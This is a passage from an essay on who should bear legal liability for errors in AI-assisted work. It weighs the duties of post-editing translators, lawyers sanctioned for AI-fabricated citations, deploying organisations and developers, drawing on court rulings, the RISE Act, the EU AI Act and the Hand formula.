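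The agency's choice of system would matter more where it made careful correction impractical. Suppose an agency runs a 200-page contract through a system that translates one defined term five different ways, and gives a post-editor two days to correct it. Making the term consistent might mean retranslating much of the contract. If one wrong term remains and costs the client money, the agency's choice of system and deadline contributed more to the loss than the post-editor's oversight did. A court that held both liable could assign the post-editor a small share of the damages.

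Panezi and O'Shea also want due diligence standards for certifying machine-drafted legal translations, but they do not set out what the standards would contain. The standards could usefully require the certificate to state who chose the system and whether the translator compared the entire text with its source. Readers would then know what the signature covered, and a court would have evidence of who controlled the work.

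They also object to the phrase "human in the loop" because they think it understates the role of translators, whose past work trains the systems and whose expertise makes the output trustworthy. This is a good argument for better pay and status, but a weaker one for excusing a translator from liability for a careless check, because a reader who trusts the certificate relies on that expertise.

### Whether post-editors can refuse

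Panezi and O'Shea concede that a translator can always turn down the job. An agency could object with some force that a professional who knows they cannot check 10,000 words by the morning should not agree to do it, and that the reader who relies on the result cannot know how little time the translator had. *Courting disaster* argues that even a translator who accepts a very low rate must deliver an adequate translation.

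The objection is strongest when the translator knew what they were accepting. Someone who sees the draft only after taking the job may discover too late that it needs retranslating. Refusal also does little for the patient if the hospital sends the letter to a less careful translator. Polish sworn translators can rarely refuse work from a court or the police, so they may not be free to reject a machine's draft from either.

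Besides refusing, translators can ask for more time or return the file with a written warning that they checked only part of it. A hospital that sends the letter to a patient despite that warning has knowingly taken the risk and should bear most of the liability. A translator who approves a partly checked letter without comment has led the hospital to believe the check was complete. What the translator knew and disclosed is therefore a better guide to fault than whether they could have refused.

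The case for lower liability would be stronger if post-editors generally had to accept whatever terms agencies offered. Panezi and O'Shea claim that AI-assisted translation is already disrupting translators' negotiating power, but they provide no data on contracts or rates. *Courting disaster* also mentions falling rates at the largest agencies but gives no figures. The introduction to the 2017 standard describes machine translation as a solution for projects with "a very tight time frame and/or with a reduced budget". That explains why clients buy post-editing, but it does not show how much time or money post-editors receive.

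Paying translators by the word can discourage careful checking even if the rate is fair. Suppose a translator earns 8p a word and translates 300 words an hour, making £24 an hour. If an agency pays 4p a word for post-editing, the translator has to finish 600 words an hour to earn the same. That leaves six seconds per word instead of twelve. Six seconds may be enough if the draft is good, since most sentences will need no changes. But every correction takes time and earns nothing extra, so the translator loses money by checking more thoroughly. Paying by the hour would remove this penalty, but the agency would then need another way to discourage slow work.

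### The Polish ruling on a machine-translated book

The district court for Poznań Stare Miasto in Poland dealt with a low price and poor supervision in a dispute over a student's use of Google Translate on a 2013 translation job (case XII GC 669/17). According to Slator, the student had used it for 92% of the text.

The agency had agreed to supply a professional translator and a native speaker to edit the text, which was supposed to be fit for professional use. Wołoszyk, the expert witness, found many language errors and some untranslated passages. The student was in his fifth year of computer science and had won a national English competition for secondary schools. The court decided that he was not a professional translator. In its view, a professional needs university training in translation, knowledge of the rules of translation, and practical experience and expertise in the subject of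 the text.

The court also objected to the use of a free online tool. It suggested that if the agency had known about this use, it could have been a gross violation of professional practice and might have infringed the client's intellectual property rights. That criticism would apply even to a flawless translation, because the harm comes from giving the client's text to an outside service.

Wołoszyk (2021), in *Ramy prawne i kontraktowe*, a presentation to Polish specialist translators, stresses that a low price did not excuse the agency's failure to meet quality requirements. He also argues that an agency cannot rely on a contractual cap on its liability if it falsely promised a human translation and then failed to supervise the work, which he would treat as deliberate harm. The agency was claiming its fee, so the court did not need to go that far to reject the claim.

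The ruling is better evidence of an agency's duty to supervise than of the post-editor's duties. The student chose the tool himself, so he resembles the first of Panezi and O'Shea's two translators, but he was not a party to the case. The agency had also appealed by February 2021. Krzysztof Zdanowski, the head of a Polish translation company, said that few people in the industry paid attention to the case, but he hoped it would push agencies to use machine translation more professionally.

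### How far the model extends to other AI outputs

A translator reviewing a machine's draft can compare it with the complete source text. Similarly, a doctor can compare an AI summary of a consultation with the recording, and a clerk can check an AI transcript of a hearing against the audio. In each case the reviewer can find omissions as well as mistakes, if they have time to go through the original.

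Reviewing a legal brief is only partly like reviewing a translation. A lawyer can look up every case cited in the draft and confirm that the quotations are correct. But the lawyer has no source text to compare with the draft to see whether it left out the client's best argument, and so has to know the law well enough to notice.

Diagnosis is less like translation. A radiologist can look at the same scan as the AI system, but the scan does not contain an agreed answer in words. Two competent radiologists may disagree about what it shows, and it may take a later biopsy to settle the matter. In a benefits case, an official can check the recorded income against the claimant's payslips, but must judge whether the claimant is well enough to work.

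The second useful feature of translation is that a trained reviewer could have produced the text without the machine. Many doctors and lawyers are in the same position. An official who receives a fraud-risk score based on thousands of past claims, however, cannot repeat the calculation. They can check whether the system used the right income and address, but they have no comparable way to tell whether a score of 80 should have been 40.

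The suitability check in ISO 18587 is easier to transfer because it takes place before anyone reviews an output. A benefits office could likewise check whether its staff can find the errors a scoring system is likely to make. If they can't, the office would need to test the scores against past cases with known outcomes, since an official's signature would add little protection.

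## The case for holding the person who signs liable

Many judges and professional regulators think whoever approves an AI system's output should answer for its errors. Most would hold the reviewer liable alongside others, such as the reviewer's employer. A bill in the US Senate would go further by protecting the developer from liability when a professional uses its system to serve a client.

### Why the signer should answer

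The main argument is that the signer is the last person who can stop an error. For the Polish discharge letter, that person was the translator, who needed only a few seconds to compare the number of tablets in the original and the translation. The developer never saw the letter, and the hospital could set up a good process but could not read the translation.

English judges once gave great weight to who had the last chance to avoid the harm. In *Davies v Mann* (1842), a man tied his donkey's front feet together and left it on a public road, where a wagon ran it over. He had been careless, but he still won because the driver could have avoided the donkey by taking ordinary care. At the time, courts could not divide a loss, so a claimant who was partly at fault would otherwise have received nothing. Parliament allowed courts to divide losses in 1945, and the rule lost most of its importance.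 Being last to act is therefore a good reason for a reviewer to bear part of a loss, but a weaker reason to bear all of it.

The signer is often a licensed professional. States license doctors and lawyers because patients and clients cannot easily judge their work. A regulator can take away a professional's licence but has no similar power over a software company. People also rely on the signer's name. A judge who reads a brief, for example, assumes that the lawyer who signed it has read the cases it cites. A professional who could have refused to sign has also accepted responsibility for that particular document, which the developer may not know exists.

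A signature also makes fault easier to prove. The patient can show that the translator was careless using only the two texts and evidence of how the translator checked them, but to prove the same of a developer she may have to find out why its system wrote "two".

American courts have taken this view in many cases about AI-written briefs. In April 2026, Judge Kai Scott held that lawyers who hand their work to AI still owe their usual professional duties, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *It Will Be Your Name and License on the Line, Not Chatgpt's* (2026) reports. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) advises lawyers to check AI output as thoroughly as the tool and the task require. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, said in 2024 that doctors who choose to use AI accept responsibility for how they respond to its recommendations.

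### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs or files a paper in a US federal civil case certifies that its legal arguments are based on existing law or a serious argument for changing it, and that its factual claims are supported by evidence or likely to be. The lawyer certifies this to the best of their knowledge, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

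Judges ask what a reasonable lawyer would have done when signing, so an honest belief that the citations were real is no defence. A ruling reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) requires the responsible lawyer to have personally read and verified every citation, whatever its source. An Oklahoma federal judge wrote in *Mattox* (2025) that the duty "cannot be outsourced to technology or delegated to co-counsel".

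A penalty under Rule 11 does not depend on harm. Some lawyers have argued that the invented cases they cited did no damage because real cases supported the same points. An Alabama judge called that "a stroke of pure luck" and refused to reduce the penalty. But the rule aims to deter misconduct and does not compensate the lawyer's client, who has to bring a separate claim for any loss.

England has no single rule of this kind. Lawyers there have a duty not to mislead the court, and their professional codes require competent work. A judge can refer them to their regulator or order them to pay costs wasted by their improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct. In the worst cases, the judge can start proceedings for contempt of court, which can end in prison.

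### Mata and Ayinde

The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, claiming that a serving cart had injured his knee. His lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a brief but was not allowed to appear in the federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it. LoDuca did not look up the cases it cited, several of which did not exist. After Avianca's lawyers said they could not find them, Schwartz and LoDuca filed what they presented as the text of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

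Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each real judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake decision. He wrote that existing rules give lawyers "a gatekeeping role". But he added that the case would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem promptly, so he was punishing them for more than signing carelessly. According to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*, the incident led several judges to issue orders about AI in their own courts.

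In England, Frederick Ayinde brought a housing claim against Haringey council. His barrister's written case cited five authorities that did not exist. She denied using AI, and Regan (2025), in *The insider*, notes that there is no accepted explanation of where the false citations came from. The first judge still ordered the barrister and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each towards the council's costs. He could do so because the lawyers had put false authorities before the court, whatever their origin.

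In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* (2025), two senior judges of the High Court of Justice then decided that the barrister's conduct was serious enough for contempt proceedings. They did not start any, partly because she was very junior and might not have had proper supervision, and referred her to her regulator instead.

In *Al-Haroun*, which the judges heard at the same time, a solicitor used legal research that his client had done with AI, without checking it. Of 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist. The client accepted the blame, but the judges found it extraordinary that a lawyer had relied on his client for legal research, and they referred this solicitor to his regulator too. They held that lawyers who use someone else's AI research must check it, as they would a trainee's work.

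### How courts divide the penalty

American appeal courts had become less forgiving by 2026. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held in *Fletcher v. Experian* that lawyers could no longer plead ignorance of the risks. In June, the Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers in *LNU v. Blanche*, according to the law firm Steptoe.

Five days after that ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, penalised all four lawyers in a dispute over legal fees. Both sides had cited invented cases. Each side had a lead lawyer from another state, who wrote the briefs, and a local lawyer, whom the court's rules required. All four lawyers' names were on the signature lines, but none had checked the citations.

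| Signer | Part in the filings | Fine | Other penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's lead lawyer | Drafted with an AI tool | $2,500 | Removed from the case, barred from the district for two years, training on AI |
| City's lead lawyer | Researched with an AI tool and ignored her firm's rule on checking its output | $3,500 | Removed from the case, barred from the district for two years |
| Plaintiff's local lawyer | Discussed the drafts but did not check the citations | $1,000 | Removed from the case |
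| City's local lawyer | Let the lead lawyer add his signature and did not read the briefs | $1,000 | Removed from the case |

Judge Sharion Aycock found that all four had broken Rule 11 and referred them all for disciplinary proceedings. They were all liable because they had signed, but their fines depended on their conduct. She held the lead lawyers more responsible because they had written the briefs, and found that they had acted in bad faith. The local lawyers had only been careless, though she called the case a prime example of the risk of "serving as a rubberstamp". They paid smaller fines even though they came closest to being a final check, since their job included overseeing the lawyers from other states.

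A court may penalize only some of the people who signed a document. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), an Alabama judge held only three of the five lawyers who had signed a motion responsible for its invented citations, according to ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*.

In December 2025, another Mississippi judge, Carlton Reeves, divided a penalty between a lawyer and his client. The client, Mohan Pauliah, was a former assistant professor suing the University of Mississippi Medical Center over his dismissal. He had signed a statement of more than 40 pages containing quotations that AI had made up and attributed to witnesses' pre-trial testimony. eDiscovery Today's *Multiple Fabricated Quotations from the Depositions in the Case* (2026) quotes the judge's order at length.

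At the hearing, the two men largely blamed each other. The lawyer said that each had drafted about half the statement, while Pauliah claimed to have written only two or three paragraphs, which Judge Reeves called "preposterous". Reeves did not have to establish who wrote each passage, because Pauliah admitted that he had used AI and had not reviewed the statement before signing it, and the lawyer accepted that it was his job to review whatever his client prepared. Reeves ordered the lawyer to pay the other side $4,000 and take a course on AI errors, and ordered Pauliah to pay $1,000.

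In this case, the person who used AI paid less than the person who should have checked the result, the reverse of *Withers*. The lawyer was much better placed to notice the errors because, as Exterro's *Hallucinating the Facts* points out, he had questioned the witnesses himself and had the transcripts. The two rulings are compatible if a reviewer's share of the liability depends on how easily they could have caught the error as well as on who introduced it.

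### Whether the signer has the time and information

Reviewers may object that they lack the time to check. This is a weak excuse for invented citations, because a lawyer can confirm that a case exists in about two minutes using a legal database, or 23 cases in about 46 minutes. A lawyer who cannot manage this before a deadline can ask for an extension or cite fewer cases. The objection is stronger for a hospital doctor whose employer decides how many scans they must read in a shift and who cannot easily refuse to sign.

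Reviewers may also lack information. Neither local lawyer in *Withers* knew that the lead lawyer had used AI, but this made little difference because lawyers have to check citations whoever found them. Information matters more when a reviewer can use it to decide where to look. Suppose a scan-reading tool often misses small tumours close to the ribs. A radiologist who knows this can examine that area more carefully, but one who hasn't been told may reasonably trust the tool there as much as anywhere else.

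A lawyer's opponents and the judge can also look up an invented case, so the lawyer is not the last person who can catch it. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 after finding that 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. But it refused to award the other side legal fees because that side's lawyers had not detected the fakes (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2025). A patient has no opposing lawyer to check her translated discharge letter, so the last-person argument applies more strongly to her translator than to the lawyers courts have punished.

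Judges sometimes sign invented material themselves. Judge Henry Wingate's orders in a dispute over a Mississippi law on diversity programmes contained fabricated parties and quotations and cited a nonexistent case. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* that the Fifth Circuit cancelled his injunction against the law on 22 October 2026 and gave the case to another judge. Rule 11 does not apply to judges, and they are immune from damages claims over their judicial decisions. The parties' main protection against such errors is an appeal.

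Courts can also hurt clients when they respond to a lawyer's carelessness. A family in Alabama lost a trust dispute in April 2026 when the state's Supreme Court dismissed their appeal because of their lawyer's fake citations, according to Fortune (2026). To recover any loss, they would have to sue the lawyer and show that the appeal had a real chance of success. The court also barred the lawyer from filing there again unless a second lawyer signs off. This requirement will help only if the second lawyer checks more than the local lawyers in *Withers* did.

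### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, in the U.S. Senate on 12 June 2025. It would give AI developers who meet certain conditions a safe harbour from liability for errors their systems make when "learned professionals" use them in serving clients. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), from the senator's office, gives physicians, attorneys, engineers and financial advisers as examples. These professionals would keep their legal duty to verify the systems' outputs and stand behind their advice.

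To qualify, a developer would have to do the following:

- publish a model card, which describes how the developer trained and tested the system and where it performs badly;
- publish a model specification, which sets out how the developer has instructed the system to behave;
- give professionals clear documentation of the system's known limits and suitable uses;
- update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a significant new kind of failure.

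The developer must publish the model card and specification before deploying the system. According to LegisTrack's *RISE Act of 2025*, the developer may remove only trade secrets unrelated to safety from the specification, and must justify each removal in writing. Its protection from liability would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct.

The bill was still in the Senate's commerce committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

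The proposal resembles an American rule for prescription drugs, under which a manufacturer can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors. It would help a radiologist who currently knows little about a tool's weaknesses. But if a system gets one dose in 200 wrong, a reviewer who knows that figure still does not know which letter contains the error. The developer could reduce the error rate for every user by improving the system, but the safe harbour would weaken its financial incentive to do so.

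The bill would also change who pays. Suppose an AI tool fails to mark a tumour, a radiologist misses it too, and a jury values the patient's loss at $1 million and considers the developer half to blame. If the developer qualifies for the safe harbour, it pays nothing. Depending on state law, either the radiologist and the hospital cover the developer's $500,000 share or the patient goes without it. The radiologist's mistake is a good reason to make the radiologist pay something, but not to excuse the developer from paying.

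The developer of the system that translated the discharge letter might get no protection. PolicySoup describes learned professionals as licensed, but the United States does not require translators to have a licence, so a freelance translator would probably not count as a learned professional.

### Outputs with nothing to check against

All these court cases concerned text that a lawyer could compare with a record, such as a law report or a transcript. None of the courts penalized a lawyer for failing to notice that an AI system had left out a good argument. The cases therefore strongly support holding translators liable for a wrong number, but only weakly support holding a benefits official liable for approving a wrong fraud-risk score.

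Defenders of signer liability can reply that the law requires only reasonable checks, so an official who confirms the facts that went into the score has not been careless. This is fair to the official, but the claimant still has a wrong score and would have to bring any claim against whoever chose or built the scoring system. Making the official pay anyway would not help them find the error, and might lead them to reject accurate high scores to protect themselves.

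Another reply is that people should not sign what they cannot check. An unqualified signature on such a score gives the false impression that someone has assessed it. But a junior official may have no real power to refuse, so a more practical rule would require reviewers to state what they checked when they sign, as a translator could on a certificate. The official would remain liable for the facts they had confirmed, and the claimant would know which part of the decision to challenge.

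## The case for holding the deploying organisation liable

A junior official who cannot refuse to sign works under conditions set by the benefits office, which chose the scoring system, decided how many cases the official must close in a day, and wrote the rules on when staff may depart from a score. Supporters of deployer liability argue that an organisation with this much control over the checking should answer for the errors that get through.

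The hospital had similar control over the freelance translator who approved the discharge letter. It bought the AI system, chose which letters to run through it, and set the fee and the deadline. It also kept the savings. If human translation costs 8p a word and post-editing 4p, the hospital saves £20 on a 500-word letter, or £200,000 a year on 10,000 letters. One injury like the patient's would cancel that saving, but the hospital has little financial reason to consider this if the translator bears the loss.

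The hospital can also learn more from mistakes than a single translator can, because it can collect every translator's corrections. If it finds that the system often gets doses wrong, it can stop using the system for letters that include them. It can also insure against claims and spread the premium over thousands of letters, which a freelancer cannot do.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people with limited control over an automated system end up taking the blame when it fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the human operator similarly protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed, bought and managed it.

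One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe but kept the reactor running.

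Elish finds the same pattern in aviation. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots raised the aircraft's nose when they should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. News reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the parts on other planes. Under American certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. So when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can count as having failed. A software company that tells customers to check every output can use the same reasoning to blame whoever did the checking.

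Her most recent example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the manufacturer's automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Htin notes in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. The driver pleaded guilty to a lesser offence in 2023. She had been streaming a television show and bore some of the blame, but Uber had given her the job of watching a car that usually drove itself.

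Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. The difference matters, because Uber did pay the family. Vicarious liability means an employed reviewer seldom has to compensate the victim alone. Elish's argument is stronger for freelancers, and for penalties that an employer cannot take on, such as a criminal conviction or the loss of a licence.

Sometimes the manufacturer takes the blame instead of the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians could not have known that it had malfunctioned, and investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the press reported the accidents.

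### Rules that require a human

Legislators can encourage this shift of blame by requiring human oversight without checking whether it works. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies, including laws, proposals and guidance documents, on how officials should oversee algorithms. It concluded that most research contradicts the policies' shared assumption that people can oversee algorithms reliably.

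He argues that this leads to a second flaw: a reviewer's presence makes a faulty algorithm seem safe enough to use, then lets agencies and vendors "foist accountability for algorithmic harms onto lower-level human operators". The problem persists. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human review as the safeguard that American policymakers are quickly adopting by default.

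Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, and provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved this justification. Adding a human reviewer would not make an algorithm acceptable if it were untrustworthy or violated fundamental rights.

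This proposal covers the approval of algorithms, not who should compensate people for errors, but it would help a claimant in court. A benefits office that had published no evidence that its staff could spot a wrong fraud-risk score would struggle to blame the official who missed one.

### When a reviewer can fairly be responsible

The American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) accept in *Humans in the Loop* that blaming a reviewer can be legitimate if the reviewer has the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. A reviewer without these is what Elish and Tim Hwang called a "liability sponge", someone who takes on legal and moral responsibility without being able to affect the result.

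Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles that a human might play, including correcting errors, explaining decisions, slowing a system down and taking responsibility for it. These roles require different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who explains a decision needs only to understand how the system reached it. Someone who is there to take responsibility, a "liability sponge", only has to be present. Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to specify which role they intend the human to play, or to make the organisations that build or use the system do so.

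A reviewer may be formally allowed to overrule an algorithm but have good reason not to. Many American states require doctors to consult one before prescribing opioids. The company behind one such tool, NarxCare, says that its score does not replace a doctor's diagnosis. But a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing, even though researchers worry that the tool wrongly flags cancer patients. The threat of prosecution comes from the state, so the doctor's employer could relieve only part of the pressure.

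The professors mainly recommend regulating the person and the machine as one system. They point to American rules on automatic train control, which require designers to keep the operator actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time, to warn the operator adequately before they must act, and to show why the system did what it did. This approach creates duties for developers as well as deployers. In translation, for example, a developer could highlight every number in a draft, but only the hospital could give the translator enough time to check them.

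### Chatbot rulings in Canada and Germany

Courts have already rejected deployers' attempts to blame the machine. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounted fares after his grandmother died. According to its answer, he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on another page of the site, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

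In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot had provided. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website less than another. He received about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind courts.

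A higher court in Germany reached a similar result in May 2026. A cosmetic clinic's chatbot had described the two managing doctors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, though neither had completed specialist training. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued the clinic and later published the judgment.

The clinic told the Higher Regional Court of Hamm that nobody had decided what the chatbot would answer. It said a contractor had built the chatbot and trained it only on the clinic's own web pages and similar material, which contained no false claims about the two doctors. The court held that the chatbot was a technical tool under the clinic's control, so its answers were the clinic's own conduct. As evidence of control, the court cited how easily the clinic had fixed the problem after the complaint, by having the chatbot instructed to answer neutrally about specialist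 titles and adding a filter to block the word for "specialist".

The court also rejected the argument that the clinic could not have foreseen the error. Patients considering cosmetic treatment would obviously ask about the doctors' qualifications, and the clinic could have made sure before launch that the chatbot did not invent any.

The court ordered the clinic to stop making the false claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and to pay the association €260 in costs. It awarded no damages, since the case concerned unfair competition and no patient had brought an injury claim. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not final in June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) interprets the German and Canadian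 decisions as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other content on a company's website.

No human approved the answers in either case, so neither court had to decide whether a company could blame a reviewer. The German judgment suggests that hiring a freelancer to approve the chatbot's answers would probably not have protected the clinic, because German unfair-competition law makes a business responsible for its contractors as well as its employees. An English hospital that used a freelance translator might also be liable, because its duty to patients is non-delegable.

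### Professional firms

Clients of professional firms usually hold the firm responsible when AI-assisted work goes wrong. In 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the country's employment department. The report reviewed a system that automatically penalises jobseekers. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of a language model from OpenAI.

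The department had hired Deloitte, so it did not need to find out which consultant had failed to check the references. The refund settled a dispute between a client and its supplier, so it is no precedent for compensating third parties. The department also said that the report's recommendations had not changed. But the outcome shows how easily a client can hold an organisation responsible when the two have a contract.

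Courts can also hold law firms responsible for their lawyers' conduct. Under Rule 11, an American firm must share responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. In *Mata*, the judge fined the firm along with the two lawyers. In *Ayinde*, the English judges warned that in future cases they would ask whether managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers had taken practical steps to prevent the misuse of AI.

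### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives deployers a direct duty to organise human oversight. Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft because it left nobody responsible for the person and the machine together. Under that draft, developers had to design systems that people could oversee, but deployers only had to follow the developer's instructions. Deployers did not have to train the overseer, give that person authority or prevent fatigue.

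The final Act partly fixes this. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them. Article 14 requires the system itself to be designed so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking), and override or stop it.

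The Act does not set a maximum caseload or a minimum time for each review. A benefits office could therefore give a trained official full authority to reject scores but only two minutes per case. A regulator could argue that the duty to support overseers includes giving them enough time, but the wording is open to dispute.

These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. An ordinary translation tool for discharge letters would probably fall outside both groups. In the United States, health providers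 already have to arrange human review of such translations.

The Act gives injured people no right to damages, but once its duties apply, claimants could cite them as evidence of what a reasonable deployer would have done.

### The Hand formula

Htin, a lawyer writing in the digest of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, proposes that courts hearing negligence claims ask whether the reviewer could influence the outcome or was only a "warm body". Crootof and colleagues use that phrase more narrowly, for people whom an organisation keeps in the process to protect their jobs.

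Htin bases the test on a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is negligent if it failed to take a precaution for which

B < P × L,

where B is the burden or cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If a precaution would prevent only some of the harm, P should be the amount by which it reduces the probability. English courts weigh similar factors but do not usually put them into a formula.

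Suppose one discharge letter in 5,000 contains an error that causes a £200,000 injury, an expected loss of £40 a letter. An automatic comparison of the numbers costs £2 a letter and would prevent half of these injuries, saving an expected £20, so the hospital would be negligent to leave it out. A second, independent translation costs £40 a letter and would save only £36 even if it prevented nine in ten injuries, so the formula would not require it.

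Htin points out that the formula doesn't work for some reviewers. A hospital may buy a diagnostic tool because it detects patterns in scans that doctors cannot see. The burden of checking its output then "approaches infinity", and a doctor can't be negligent for failing to do the impossible. But the hospital could have taken affordable precautions, such as testing the tool on past scans with known diagnoses.

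He would therefore find a deployer negligent if it put a person in the loop without designing the review around what people can do. He suggests, for example, that judges record their reasoning before they see an algorithm's risk score, so that the score does not sway them. He also wants systems to show when a case differs from their training data, and hospitals to train staff on how their tools fail.

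If a deployer skips such steps to save money and serious harm follows, the breach will be harder to prove than Htin suggests. Htin claims it will be "mathematically evident", but a court would need to know how often the system fails and how many failures the missing precaution would have prevented. Few organisations collect this information. Htin acknowledges this gap and proposes that deployers report major failures and near-misses to a central database.

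His test would not excuse every reviewer. The translator of the discharge letter had real influence over the result and could share liability with the hospital. The official who received an unexplained fraud-risk score had much less influence, so the office that relied on the score would be the more suitable defendant.

### Scapegoats and staged reviews

A liable organisation may protect itself by disciplining its staff. Green describes a case in Detroit in which a false facial-recognition match led to a wrongful arrest and the police department disciplined the people involved. Htin describes a similar problem for social workers who use predictive algorithms. They are at fault for ignoring the data if they override the system and a tragedy follows, but they are also at fault if they accept a discriminatory result.

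Organisations may also require reviews only to have a record of them. A benefits office could make officials tick ten boxes before accepting each score but give them no extra time to do it. Even good design guidance can be reduced to paperwork. One framework that Htin recommends has 36 questions about how people and AI systems work together, and a deployer could answer all of them without changing anyone's workload.

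Courts could look beyond the sign-off records and ask how many cases each reviewer handled per hour, what training they had, and what happened to staff who disagreed with the system. The deployer holds most of this evidence, so claimants would need a court to order its disclosure. Strict liability would solve the problem more directly. A hospital would have to pay for every wrong dose, even if it had a completed checklist, though it might still blame the translator internally.

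### What a small deployer can test

A small clinic cannot inspect a language model and has little power to negotiate with the company that built it, but the German ruling shows that it does not always need to do either. Before putting its chatbot online, the clinic in that case could have taken a minute to ask it whether the doctors were specialists.

Rare errors are much harder for a small organisation to find. If a system gets the dose wrong in one letter in 200, a clinic would have to check about 600 letters to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake. At ten letters a week, that would take more than a year, and an update to the system could make the results out of date. The developer could run the test once for all its customers. It is therefore fair to hold a small deployer liable for obvious errors and for using a tool on unsuitable work, but hard to justify holding it liable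 for rare faults that only large-scale testing would reveal.

### The professional's own duty

Reviewers might also become less careful if their employers always paid, but a court can hold a deployer liable without releasing the reviewer. In *Withers*, the city's lead lawyer ignored her firm's rule on checking AI output. She had the authority and the ability to look up the cases, so she met most of the conditions that Crootof and colleagues set for holding a reviewer responsible. Fining her would not prevent a court from also making her firm compensate a client.

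A greater danger is that a liable organisation will interfere with professional judgement. If a hospital has to pay for every missed tumour, its managers may decide that a radiologist who followed the AI tool is easier to defend in court than one who overruled it, and require a written explanation for each disagreement. A busy radiologist might then accept results they would otherwise have questioned. The hospital could reduce this pressure by requiring the same explanation when the radiologist agrees with the tool, though every scan would then take longer to review.

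## The case for holding the developer liable

A hospital that has to pay for every wrong dose can check its letters more carefully or stop using the translation system, but it cannot retrain the system. Only the developer can reduce the number of errors in the drafts themselves.

The developer's ability to reduce errors matters more as the number of customers grows. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each translate 10,000 letters a year with the same system, and it gets the dose wrong in one letter in 200. Reviewers receive 50,000 wrong drafts a year. If they catch 95% of these, 2,500 wrong letters reach patients. The developer could prevent 1,250 of them by halving the system's error rate. Without that change, reviewers across all 1,000 hospitals would have to catch 97.5% of the errors to get the same result.

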